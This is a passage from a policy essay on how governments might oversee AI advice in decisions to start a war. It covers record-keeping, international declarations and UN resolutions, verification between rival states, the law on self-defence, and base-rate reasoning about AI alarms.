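| Stated confidence | Whether the uncertainty disappeared on the way to the minister | US intelligence analysts must explain uncertainty |
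| Who saw the output | Who had a chance to object | Distribution lists, where offices keep them |
| Who dissented, and why | Whether leaders knew of the doubts | US intelligence estimates normally note agencies' dissents |
| Time spent on review | Whether the check was a formality | No specific duty |

No public rule in the United States, Britain or Australia appears to require all eight for advice on war. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but this duty does not cover military systems. The targeting records that the Senate committee proposed for 2027 would not cover advice on war.

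In the policy report compiled by Erskine, Logan mentions that Australia's Inspector-General found AI governance boards in many agencies. But a board can approve a tool without anyone keeping a record of what analysts ask it. The Inspector-General could test whether agencies keep adequate records by choosing a few past assessments and asking the agencies to reconstruct them.

A duty to keep records depends on people's willingness to follow it. The Cabinet Office's guidance in 2001 already said that minutes should give the reasons for a decision as well as the conclusion, but officials still took no minutes at some of Blair's meetings on Iraq. In the 2025 Signal conversation about Yemen, an official set some messages to delete automatically. Software can log its own use, which makes it more reliable than a busy private secretary, but only if ministers and their staff use the official system.

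Automatic logs would create a different problem. If 300 analysts each asked a model 40 questions a day during a two-month crisis, the logs would contain about 720,000 exchanges, nearly five times the number of documents that Chilcot's committee studied. Investigators would need software to search them, and might miss exchanges that it failed to find. It would help if someone marked each output when it went into a briefing, so that an inquiry did not have to find it ten years later.

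Recording dissent by name may also discourage it. In 2009 Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, defended keeping cabinet minutes secret by arguing that ministers must be able to disagree without fearing that they would later have to answer for views their colleagues had rejected. An adviser who doubted a popular forecast might have the same fear. A reasonable compromise would be to seal the dissent for a fixed period but let a cleared committee or inquiry read it at once. Sealing it until everyone involved had retired would protect the leader more than the adviser.

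### Why technical transparency is not enough

A complete log would still not show the public why the government thought a war was worth fighting. Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, another contributor to the report compiled by Erskine, argues that technical transparency should not take priority over social and political transparency or come at its expense. She thinks the two should go together as far as possible, and regards both as part of making a decision for war legitimate in a democracy.

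A government could publish a model's error rate, its data sources and a chart of the factors behind its warning without disclosing what the government hoped to achieve, which peaceful options it had rejected, or how many deaths it was prepared to accept. A minister could even use the technical detail to avoid those questions, since the chart would look like an answer. The error rate also cannot be used to determine how much risk of attack a country should tolerate before it attacks first.

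Iraq shows why the political reasons need their own record. Before the war, Blair emphasised the threat from weapons he said Iraq possessed. After searches found no stockpiles, he told the Commons that Saddam Hussein had kept "the intent and the capability". Chilcot noted that this was not the explanation Blair had given before the conflict. Parliament could compare the two explanations without secret papers because the earlier speeches were in its own published record.

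Governments can't publish everything. Erskine and Miller describe deliberations on national security as necessarily secretive, and a state that revealed which signals its warning system relied on would show its adversaries how to fool it. But a government can usually state its aim, its legal grounds and the alternatives it considered without revealing such secrets. It could also say whether AI contributed to its assessment of the threat, so that legislators would at least know what to ask about in a closed session.

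Deeks proposes that defence departments be open about their reviews of AI errors, using investigations of civilian casualties as a model. The Pentagon's long silence about the Minab school strike is a discouraging example. A legislature could set a deadline for such reviews and require at least a public summary, so that the department that made the mistake doesn't also decide when others learn about it.

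## What have states promised one another?

Foreign governments see even less of a decision to go to war than a legislature does, though they may be the ones attacked. Since 2023, states have agreed on several texts about military AI, parts of which cover how a state should organise itself. None is legally binding, so a government that ignores one breaks only a political promise.

### The texts of 2023 and 2024

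The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, the first in the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) series. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers that November. There were 54 by March 2024, when Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported that the endorsers were setting up three working groups. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China and Russia were missing from the first list.

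The declaration has ten measures. Endorsers should have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, train the people who use or approve AI, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also give each system a well-defined use and test it for that use. This last measure could matter before a war if, for example, an agency bought a forecasting model to decide where to point satellites and then used its output to justify a strike, a purpose for which no one had tested it. But endorsers should apply the measures in their "military organizations", which leaves out a prime minister's office and most civilian intelligence agencies.

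The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action. Sixty-one states supported it, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. China did not, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. That passage closely follows the 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States.

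The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in December 2024, when it passed Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also mentions the need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force", but it does so in the preamble, where the Assembly sets out its concerns, and not in the paragraphs that ask states to do something.

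Those paragraphs mostly call for more discussion. One asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises states' submissions and lists their proposals, but does not commit any state to them. The policy report compiled by Erskine was a submission to the same exercise, so the UN received detailed proposals on AI and the decision to go to war.

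### More votes, fewer great powers

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. At the committee stage, the United States, which had supported the first resolution under President Biden, joined Russia in opposing the second (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Support for the REAIM summits was falling at the same time. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). A later list has 45 names (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). Britain and France are the only permanent members of the Security Council on it, and Pakistan is the only other nuclear-armed state. RSIS (2026), a research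 school in Singapore, noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States signed, and doubted that there would be a fourth summit.

Resolution 80/58 also led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States stayed away and that Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants discussed options ranging from a treaty banning AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude it from decisions to kill people. They agreed only that more talks would be useful. States had designed the meeting to commit them to very little. Small Wars Journal explained beforehand that such "informal exchanges" normally leave no public recording and that the only required product was a factual summary.

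On 30 October 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. Uyen Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, says the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly has the final vote.

| Text | Supporters | Notable states outside or against | Closest approach to the decision to start a war |
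|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by October 2024 | China, Russia | Covers decision support and training against automation bias |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | 61 | China, Russia | Names a lower threshold for conflict as a risk, and mentions the UN Charter |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 votes | Russia, North Korea | Affirms that the Charter applies; mentions control over the use of force |
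| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 votes | United States, Russia | Sets up the Geneva talks |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | United States, China, Russia | Decision support should not replace human judgement |
| Third resolution, 2026 | 171 votes in committee | Not yet voted on by the full Assembly | Provides for a structured dialogue |

Separate UN talks, which deal only with autonomous weapons, ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and others weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

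### Is there a blind spot?

Erskine and Miller argue that international efforts have a "regulatory blind spot". Diplomats regulate weapons and the conduct of war, but limits on AI in the decision to start a war have "rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". They offer several explanations. Software that writes assessments does not look dangerous, because it is several steps removed from any killing and civilians use much the same software for other work. Governments deliberate about war in secret and don't want foreigners regulating how they do it. The problem still seems speculative, so negotiators may not have thought of it.

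Their main example is the Political Declaration, which they say discusses military AI "exhaustively in the guise of" weapons systems. This is a misreading, because the declaration says that high-consequence applications are not limited to weapons. A commentary co-written by one of the officials who developed the declaration, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), uses the term "military AI capabilities" to include systems that help defence leaders decide, "from the battlefield to the boardroom", as well as intelligence software and even payroll.

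Erskine and Miller have a stronger argument about the law. The declaration requires compliance with international law in general, but it singles out international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. A defence ministry could carry out all ten measures without asking whether an AI forecast could justify starting a war.

The Seoul Blueprint went further by listing "risks of arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict" and naming the UN Charter among the applicable law. Resolution 79/239 has nearly the same list of risks. These lists concern the start of wars, but they only describe a danger and include no request that governments change how they decide. Affirming that the Charter applies also adds little, since the Charter already bound every UN member, whether or not it used AI.

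Of the 2026 texts, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is the most specific about internal arrangements. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting, clear chains of command, reviews after operations, and a national official such as a chief responsible AI officer. It states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. A government that applied all this to the advice its cabinet receives would have many of the safeguards that scholars propose.

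But Pathways to Action mentions neither the UN Charter nor nuclear weapons, and it drops the warning about a lower threshold for conflict. It still mentions miscalculation and escalation, which can happen before a war as well as during one. If the organisers left out the nuclear passage to win China's support, they did not get that support.

The Geneva agenda came closer to this subject. *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), asked what "override mechanisms, or decision-validation processes" states need when AI contributes to decisions "with potentially strategic implications". Those decisions could easily include a cabinet's decision to go to war. India told the meeting that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. The subject has therefore been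 raised, at least as a question, though Klare's account suggests that most of the discussion was about conventional operations.

Another question on the agenda was "What is the 'military domain'?" Resolution 79/239 excludes AI in the civilian domain, and a president's advisers, a foreign ministry and a civilian intelligence agency may all count as civilian. A future agreement could have strict rules on decision support and still not cover the offices where governments decide on war. National rules have a similar gap now. The structured dialogue could easily settle this by stating that "military domain" includes any AI-assisted advice on whether to use force, whichever office produces it.

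### Why a rival cannot check

If two hostile states promised each other that a human expert would review every AI warning before their leaders saw it, neither could watch the other's review take place. Satellites can count missile launchers, but they cannot detect whether an analyst spent an hour or ten seconds reading a forecast.

Inspection would help less than it does with weapons, because inspectors can't count copies of software as they count weapons. A state could show them a tested model and use a different one the next day. It could also keep its promise for ten years and then drop the review in a crisis. A rival would learn of the breach too late to respond, if at all. Even Britain's Iraq Inquiry could not reconstruct every step of its own government's decision.

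None of the existing texts sets out a way for outsiders to check a state's safeguards. The Political Declaration calls for AI whose methods and data the state's own defence personnel can audit, and Steene and Jenks stress that it gives outsiders no such right. Pathways to Action encourages states to share information on their oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", but each state judges for itself what meets that condition.

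States have good reasons for this secrecy. A government that revealed how long its review took would tell an enemy how quickly a surprise attack would have to succeed. A weak state might even prefer its neighbours to believe that it would retaliate automatically.

An unverifiable promise also carries little information, because insincere governments can sign it too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is careful, meaning that it reviews its AI warnings. If 90 per cent of careful states and 80 per cent of careless ones would sign a declaration, a signature raises the rival's estimate only to about 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful states but only 15 per cent of careless ones would let foreign observers watch their officials handle a false alarm in an exercise, accepting observers raises the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but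 they show why a rival learns more from a measure that careless states would find awkward than from one that every state can accept.

A declaration can still do some good at home. An official who wants to delay an untested system can point out that the government has endorsed testing, and a legislature can ask what the government has done about it.

### Measures that need less trust

States can also make promises about conduct that other states can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Each navy could tell at once when the other broke the rules, and their officers met regularly to discuss complaints. A similar agreement could keep armed uncrewed vehicles a fixed distance from foreign warships. It would not cover who approved the software, but it could prevent some of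 the accidents that Deeks imagines between automated fleets. No such agreement for uncrewed vehicles is in force between the United States and either China or Russia.

The easiest measure is to publish doctrine, as the United States has done with its directive on autonomous weapons and Britain with its directive on AI. Published doctrine cannot prove what happens in a crisis, but rivals can see when it changes, which may be its main value to them. When President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum on national security AI, other governments could read the new one, except for its classified annex, and adjust their expectations.

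**Exchanges on testing** may be feasible even between rivals, because each side is safer if the other's warning system does not raise false alarms. There is a nuclear precedent. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install similar ones. States could share a list of events that any AI warning system should recognise as harmless, such as space launches and routine exercises, without revealing how well their own systems perform. Such exchanges are still at the proposal stage. In the report compiled by Erskine, Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University proposes that nuclear-armed states exchange data and do joint research on AI safety, and Benjamin Zala recommends mechanisms for exchanging information.

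**Crisis hotlines** need no agreement about internal procedure. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A leader whose automated vessel has fired by mistake could use a hotline to say so before the other side responds. This only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Pathways to Action only encourages states to consider arrangements for crisis communication. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who are otherwise hopeful about AI in crises, warn in their brief for Erskine's report that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy. They think the trust that ends a crisis often comes from meeting face to face, so a message obviously drafted by a machine might be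 less convincing.

**Notification** before an event has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews, and their warning went up to President Yeltsin. An AI warning system would need to receive such notices in a form it could use. After an accident, a state may be reluctant to report that its AI failed, because doing so would admit fault and expose a weakness. A state may also falsely call a deliberate attack a malfunction. Technical records could support an honest report. Arguello's brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* recommends that states buying military AI plan for both auditability and incident communication.

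**Review among allies** could be the most thorough, since allies already share secrets. Deeks suggests that Australia cooperate with close allies on testing and evaluating AI, in addition to testing how their systems interact. She also suggests that the Five Eyes countries state publicly what standard of care they think the law requires. Allies could go further and review each other's procedures. A visiting team could watch officials handle a simulated warning at three in the morning and note whether anyone questioned the model's output. No allies have publicly announced reviews of this kind for decisions on war.

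Such a review would work only if the ally's doubts reached the leader. Before the Iraq war, much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from Curveball, an informant whom German intelligence handled. German officials have said they warned the Americans that he might be unreliable, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his claims at the Security Council in February 2003. A smaller ally may also soften its criticism of a country it depends on for protection.

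Joint exercises can alarm the other side too. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. If allies practised responding to an AI warning, they would be wise to tell their adversaries about the exercise beforehand.

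## Would these safeguards keep a state within the law on the use of force?

The UN Charter is legally binding, unlike the declarations and resolutions on military AI. A government that attacks another state without the Security Council's authority normally has to show that it acted in self-defence. Suppose it can show only that an AI system warned of an attack and that ministers sincerely believed the warning, but no attack was coming. No international court has decided a case like this, and lawyers disagree about whether the government would have broken the Charter.

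### When is a mistaken attack unlawful?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces and other organs do. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, asks whether this rule still works when a machine acts largely on its own, since the law attributes human conduct to states and the machine's operator may have had no real influence on the outcome. She answers that people's choices, such as how they designed the machine, always lie behind what it did. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also finds that military AI creates no unique problem for state responsibility. The difficulty hardly arises with decision support, because a president who orders an attack acts for the state, whatever software the president consulted.

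A state that uses force unlawfully must stop, repair the harm and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again. The victim state could therefore ask the attacker to change how it reviews AI warnings, though no state is publicly known to have done so.

The law is less clear about honest mistakes. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that wrongly expects an attack has no right to use force, however careful it was. Ashley Deeks is more lenient in her brief for Erskine's policy report. She argues that an AI error that led to force would probably breach the law unless the state had made an "honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or had another recognised excuse, such as an event beyond its control. The mistake would have to be both sincere and one that a reasonable government with the same information would have made.

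Some state practice supports her. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for using force if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Seven other states, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims without accepting liability, so the International Court of Justice never ruled on the question.

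The excuse may be narrow. Deeks relies partly on the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who would tentatively limit it to on-the-spot reactions in the conditions of Webster's formula, with no time for deliberation. That might cover a ship's captain with two minutes to act, but it would not cover a cabinet that had discussed a forecast for three weeks, because the cabinet had time to check. Deeks suggests that a state using decision support could also rely on the excuse, but under Milanovic's version it rarely could.

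In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) without intention or negligence if it caused harm that a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen. On this view, a state that took every reasonable precaution could still be responsible. Buchan acknowledges that most scholars disagree and hold that a breach requires an intention to use force.

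Buchan's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. China called this a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter, but he admits that none of them specifically cited the prohibition on force. More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation can make it a use of force, which implies that intention is not essential.

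RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) describes an older precedent. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found the firing unjustifiable, although according to the paper the Russian commander had not been negligent. The incident predates the UN Charter by forty years, so it is weak evidence that mistakes never excuse a state today. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI is strengthening a trend towards judging states by effects, because a state's intent is hard to establish when an opaque system made the choice.

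This dispute about intention matters most for automated defence, where a machine may fire when nobody meant to attack. A cabinet that orders an invasion after a false warning clearly intends to use force. It can argue only that it believed it was acting in self-defence, so the legality of the invasion depends on whether Article 51 allows for a reasonable mistake.

Deeks's underwater fleets show how the two tests differ. Under her standard, the state whose flawed fleet sank two passing warships might escape responsibility if it had taken reasonable care in building and testing the vehicles. Under Buchan's, it would be responsible if a reasonable state would have foreseen such an error, and he thinks a state that deploys a poorly tested system should foresee almost anything the system does. For the poisoned fleet, both tests depend heavily on whether the owner should have expected the tampering.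 Deeks thinks both states whose fleets escalated probably acted unreasonably. Such an encounter might have been a freak event in 2015, but it is now easy to foresee.

### Which safeguards would count as reasonable care?

Deeks would put the burden of proof on the state that made the mistake. It would have to show that it had trained the system on enough good data, tested it in realistic conditions and reviewed whether it could operate lawfully. She would add further checks, including very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against the kind of system another state has. If governments think this goes beyond reasonable care, she suggests they adopt a higher standard of "abundance of caution" for decisions to use force. No state has publicly adopted that standard.

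Several of the safeguards that states have adopted or considered for other reasons could also serve as evidence in such a case.

| Safeguard | What it could help a state prove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | It had grounds to trust the system | In force for American autonomous weapons; a Pentagon method for assessing AI models is due in 2027 |
| Protection against tampering | It had guarded against poisoned data | American law requires a security framework |
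| Specialist review using separate sources | It did not rely on the machine alone | Proposed |
| Labels on AI-generated analysis | Leaders knew what they were relying on | Withdrawn in the United States |
| A right to challenge advice | Staff could raise innocent explanations | Guidance in Britain's defence ministry |
| Full records | It actually did all of the above | Partial duties only |

A safeguard can also count against the state that adopts it. If a ministry's rules require two independent sources and the file contains only one, the victim's lawyers can argue that the ministry fell short of its own standard of reasonable care. A recorded objection that nobody answered would be just as damaging. This gives governments a reason to write vague rules and keep few records. Deeks's burden of proof partly removes that incentive, because a state with no records could not show that it had been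 careful.

### How much does a 99 per cent accurate alarm prove?

Suppose an AI system monitoring a rival's forces detects 99 per cent of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other situations. Suppose also that one situation in 1,000 involves such preparations.

Most of its alarms are still false because real preparations are so rare. Out of 100,000 situations, it gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

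A government that attacked whenever it received such an alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. It could hardly call this a reasonable mistake, even if the supplier had truthfully described the system as 99 per cent accurate. Good testing might make its legal position worse, because ministers would have had the figures to work out that the alarm was probably false.

Independent evidence can change the result quickly. Suppose that intercepted messages also point to an attack in 80 per cent of real cases and 5 per cent of false alarms. Suppose too that a human source, independent of both, points to an attack in 70 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of false alarms.

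| What the government knows | Chance that the preparations are real |
|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 9% |
| The alarm, and intercepted messages that support it | 61% |
| The alarm, supporting messages and a supporting human source | 92% |
| The alarm, but messages that show nothing unusual | 2% |
| The alarm, and a second model that always repeats the first one's answer | 9% |

The starting figure of one in 1,000 matters just as much. In a serious crisis it might be one in 20, and the alarm alone would then be right 84 per cent of the time. But a rival in a crisis may also mobilise as a bluff, which looks much like preparing to attack. If bluffing raised the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the alarm would be right only 34 per cent of the time. Analysts could also count the same troop movements twice, first as evidence that the crisis is serious and then as the trigger for the alarm.

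Even a 92 per cent likelihood would not settle the legal question, because states sometimes prepare attacks that they never launch. Roscini (2026) argues in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that if a state may use force before an attack at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. An attack that is 92 per cent likely in six weeks would fail this test.

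Governments have met resistance when they claimed a broader right of self-defence. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and called it anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of international law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*.

Roscini thinks AI may help a state identify an incoming attack, but that necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code. A system can count tanks at a border, but it is harder to judge whether another week of talks might work, because that depends on what each government would accept, and both may still be undecided.

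An alarm that is too unreliable to justify force can still be useful. If it has a 9 per cent chance of being correct, a government has good reason to redirect a satellite or telephone the other government, since it loses little if the alarm is false. A specialist with a separate source of information could then raise or lower that estimate. A label saying that AI produced the warning would help much less, unless it also gave the share of such alarms that turn out to be correct. No state is publicly known to require that figure.

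### Misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility

A government can also drift away from the norms of restraint while its leaders still believe in them. Toni Erskine identifies two ways AI decision support could cause this.

Misplaced responsibility is the risk that leaders will feel the machine has taken over part of their duty. Erskine draws on the engineer Mary Cummings, who describes automation as a "moral buffer" that lets people feel distant from their own actions. Leaders may also think they share responsibility with the system and therefore carry less of it. Erskine replies that even when two people do wrong together, each is responsible. She argues that AI should make leaders more responsible, because people who can learn and foresee more should meet a higher standard.

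The other risk is "predicted permissibility". Judgements about last resort and proportionality are uncertain and involve competing considerations, but a system may reduce them to one confident answer. Suppose it predicts 6,000 deaths if a state attacks now and 20,000 if it waits. The comparison depends on what the designers chose to count and on whether the enemy would really attack, but it looks like proof that attacking is proportionate. If this happens often enough, officials may come to treat a favourable forecast as all that the norm requires. They would then be applying a lower standard while believing that they had exercised restraint.

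Roscini distinguishes between AI systems that organise data, those that forecast and those that recommend an action. Predicted permissibility is probably a greater danger with systems that recommend an action, since they leave ministers the least to work out.

Meeting Erskine's "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" would create the conditions in which people can fulfil the ordinary duty to refrain from unjustified force. One such condition is that a system reminds its users of their own responsibility. Erskine finds an accidental model of this in the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun. The gun first broadcasts a warning that ends "or we'll shoot", and an operator must then enter a password and give a manual command before it can fire. The word "we" reminds the operator that a person is taking part in the decision.

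A cabinet paper could carry a similar reminder, but ministers would soon stop noticing it. Having the leader explain in their own words why force is necessary, and sign the statement, would probably work better. That would address misplaced responsibility more directly than keeping a human in the loop, which ensures that someone approves the decision but not that they feel responsible for it.

Predictions of whether a use of force would be permissible need a different safeguard. Lawyers and diplomats could write down their views on necessity and proportionality before they see the forecast, and the forecast could show a range instead of one number. A more accurate model would not remove the risk that the forecast sways their judgment, and might increase it, because people find a figure more persuasive when the system has a good record.

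These safeguards are all proposals, and the risks they are meant to reduce are largely untested. Researchers have measured how often people change an answer after advice from AI, but they have not shown that leaders accept weaker grounds for war because AI supplied them.

### Would states stop learning from their mistakes?

Erskine and Jenny Davis describe a slower danger. Governments that condemn another state's unlawful war assume that the state can examine what it did and change. Erskine and Davis call this institutional learning and divide it into two steps. The state first reflects on its conduct and commits to reform, and then it changes its rules or structure so that the reform outlasts the people who made it. Their example is Britain's response to the Iraq Inquiry, though they do not consider that response perfect.

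They expect AI to weaken this ability by disrupting deliberation, hiding steps in decisions, discouraging checks and tying plans to the past. They call its gradual loss "institutional atrophy" and think it would make a state less responsive to censure. If this happened in many states, those states would also lose much of their shared understanding of when force is acceptable, and the norms themselves could decay.

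Erskine and Davis claim only that a state must be able to learn before it can adopt a norm as its own. They accept that a state may examine its conduct carefully and decide to repeat it. But a state can comply with a norm without adopting it. A government may refrain from force because it fears sanctions, the loss of an ally or defeat, without ever examining its past. The argument applies best to states that already hold inquiries and care about their reputation, since a closed government is less able to learn to begin with and so has less of that ability to lose.

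Records and independent inquiries address atrophy most directly. Governments could also learn from false alarms, which are much more common than wars. The system in the example above produces about ten false alarms for each correct alarm, so an agency could study the system's mistakes every year instead of waiting for a disaster. The Senate committee's plan for a central record of AI failures and near misses comes close to this, but it was still a proposal in December 2026. Human control of the final decision would do little to prevent atrophy, because a person can approve every decision without anyone reviewing those approvals later.

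There is no known case of AI causing institutional atrophy. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because governments have always been reluctant to admit mistakes.

### Can a machine say what success means?

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues that AI could weaken the judgement that restraint depends on. He examines two ethical principles that seem particularly well suited to machine prediction. One is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. The other discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war.

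A system cannot estimate the chance of success until someone defines success. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The odds differ for each, and patterns from other wars may not apply to any of them. Morale and luck are also hard to measure, so a forecast may give too much weight to equipment and money because there is data on them.

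Renic is more worried that leaders will stop asking what a war is for. In Vietnam, American officials relied on counts of enemy dead and dismissed the importance of Vietnamese history and culture. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a capable AI system would surely have predicted a quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The prediction would have been correct, but ministers would not have learned from it about the political collapse that followed or the slave markets that appeared on Libya's coast.

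He also warns of action bias, a tendency to act when doing nothing might be better. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to leap to one side instead of staying where they are. A screen that keeps showing ministers possible actions could have a similar effect on them.

In both wars, people lost sight of the political purpose without modern AI, so the examples show that the danger is real but not that AI makes it worse. Renic accepts that people have a poor record, and mentions the experts who expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. A current language model could also list the likely problems after a victory if asked. Nobody has tested whether such a list would be more likely to prompt a useful discussion or to persuade ministers that they no longer needed one.

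If Renic is right, accuracy tests will not solve the problem, because a forecast can be accurate about the wrong question. He recommends that governments allow extra time for deliberation and look for the points at which users lose the will or the ability to overrule a system. A rule could also require ministers to write down the aim of a war, and the peace they expect to follow it, before anyone estimates the chance of success. No government is publicly known to apply any of these measures to AI advice on war.

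### Could AI make states more law-abiding?

Deeks, Lubell and Murray recognised early on, in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, that algorithms could make decisions on force more accurate as well as cause harm. The 99 per cent alarm gives some support to the hope of greater accuracy, because its silence can be strong evidence against a war even though its sounding is weak evidence for one. If the system raises no alarm, the chance that the rival is preparing to attack falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 99,000.

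A government that had heard a frightening rumour could use that silence as a reason to wait. It would still need other sources, because the rival might have learned to hide its preparations. Leaders can also accept a comforting forecast as uncritically as an alarming one, which could leave their country open to a surprise attack.

Better AI systems might eventually change what counts as reasonable care. If reliable systems became common, a state would find it harder to excuse a mistaken attack if it had not consulted one, or had attacked even though the system had given no warning. Safeguards that only discouraged the use of AI could then make a state less likely to stay within the law.

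### Does good procedure excuse a bad decision?

A government that has tested its model, consulted its experts and kept its records may look responsible even if its reasons for war are poor. It can also hold consultations only for show. On 21 February 2022 President Putin asked the members of Russia's Security Council, on television, whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin pressed him until he gave a clear answer. Russia invaded Ukraine three days later.

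Deeks's standard could make the problem worse, because a thick file of tests and reviews would be the state's legal defence. A strict rule that mistakes never excuse a state would remove this reward for paperwork, but also one of the rewards for being careful. Under a possible compromise that Deeks mentions, though lawyers dispute it, a state that made a reasonable mistake would not have broken the law but might still have to pay for the damage. It would then have a reason to prevent errors as well as to document its precautions.

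Courts and inquiries can also ask whether a review could have changed the decision. If the experts met after the leader had already announced the war, their approval would be poor evidence of reasonable care.

### What about leaders who want a war?

A leader who has decided to fight and does not care whether the war is lawful can ignore every safeguard in the advisory process. President Trump's decision to attack Iran after officials had warned him of the dangers suggests that better information may not help either.

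To fight a war, leaders need the cooperation of ministers, officers, legislators and often allies. Some of them may refuse if they can see that the evidence is weak, and a documented objection gives them firmer grounds than a private doubt. In 2013, when the House of Commons rejected strikes on Syria, many MPs had the faulty intelligence on Iraq in mind. This check works only where people can refuse without ruining their lives, so it offers much less protection in an autocracy.

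The objection also assumes that leaders know what they want. Some are undecided, and others want to obey the law but have bad information. Testing, expert review and organised dissent can help these leaders most. These safeguards are much better suited to preventing a war started by mistake than one a leader has deliberately chosen.

Preventing a deliberate war requires rules that the leader cannot waive alone, such as a binding legislative vote before any non-urgent attack. Germany has such a rule, but British and American leaders have ordered attacks without a vote. A binding vote would restrain a leader intent on war whether or not the government used AI.
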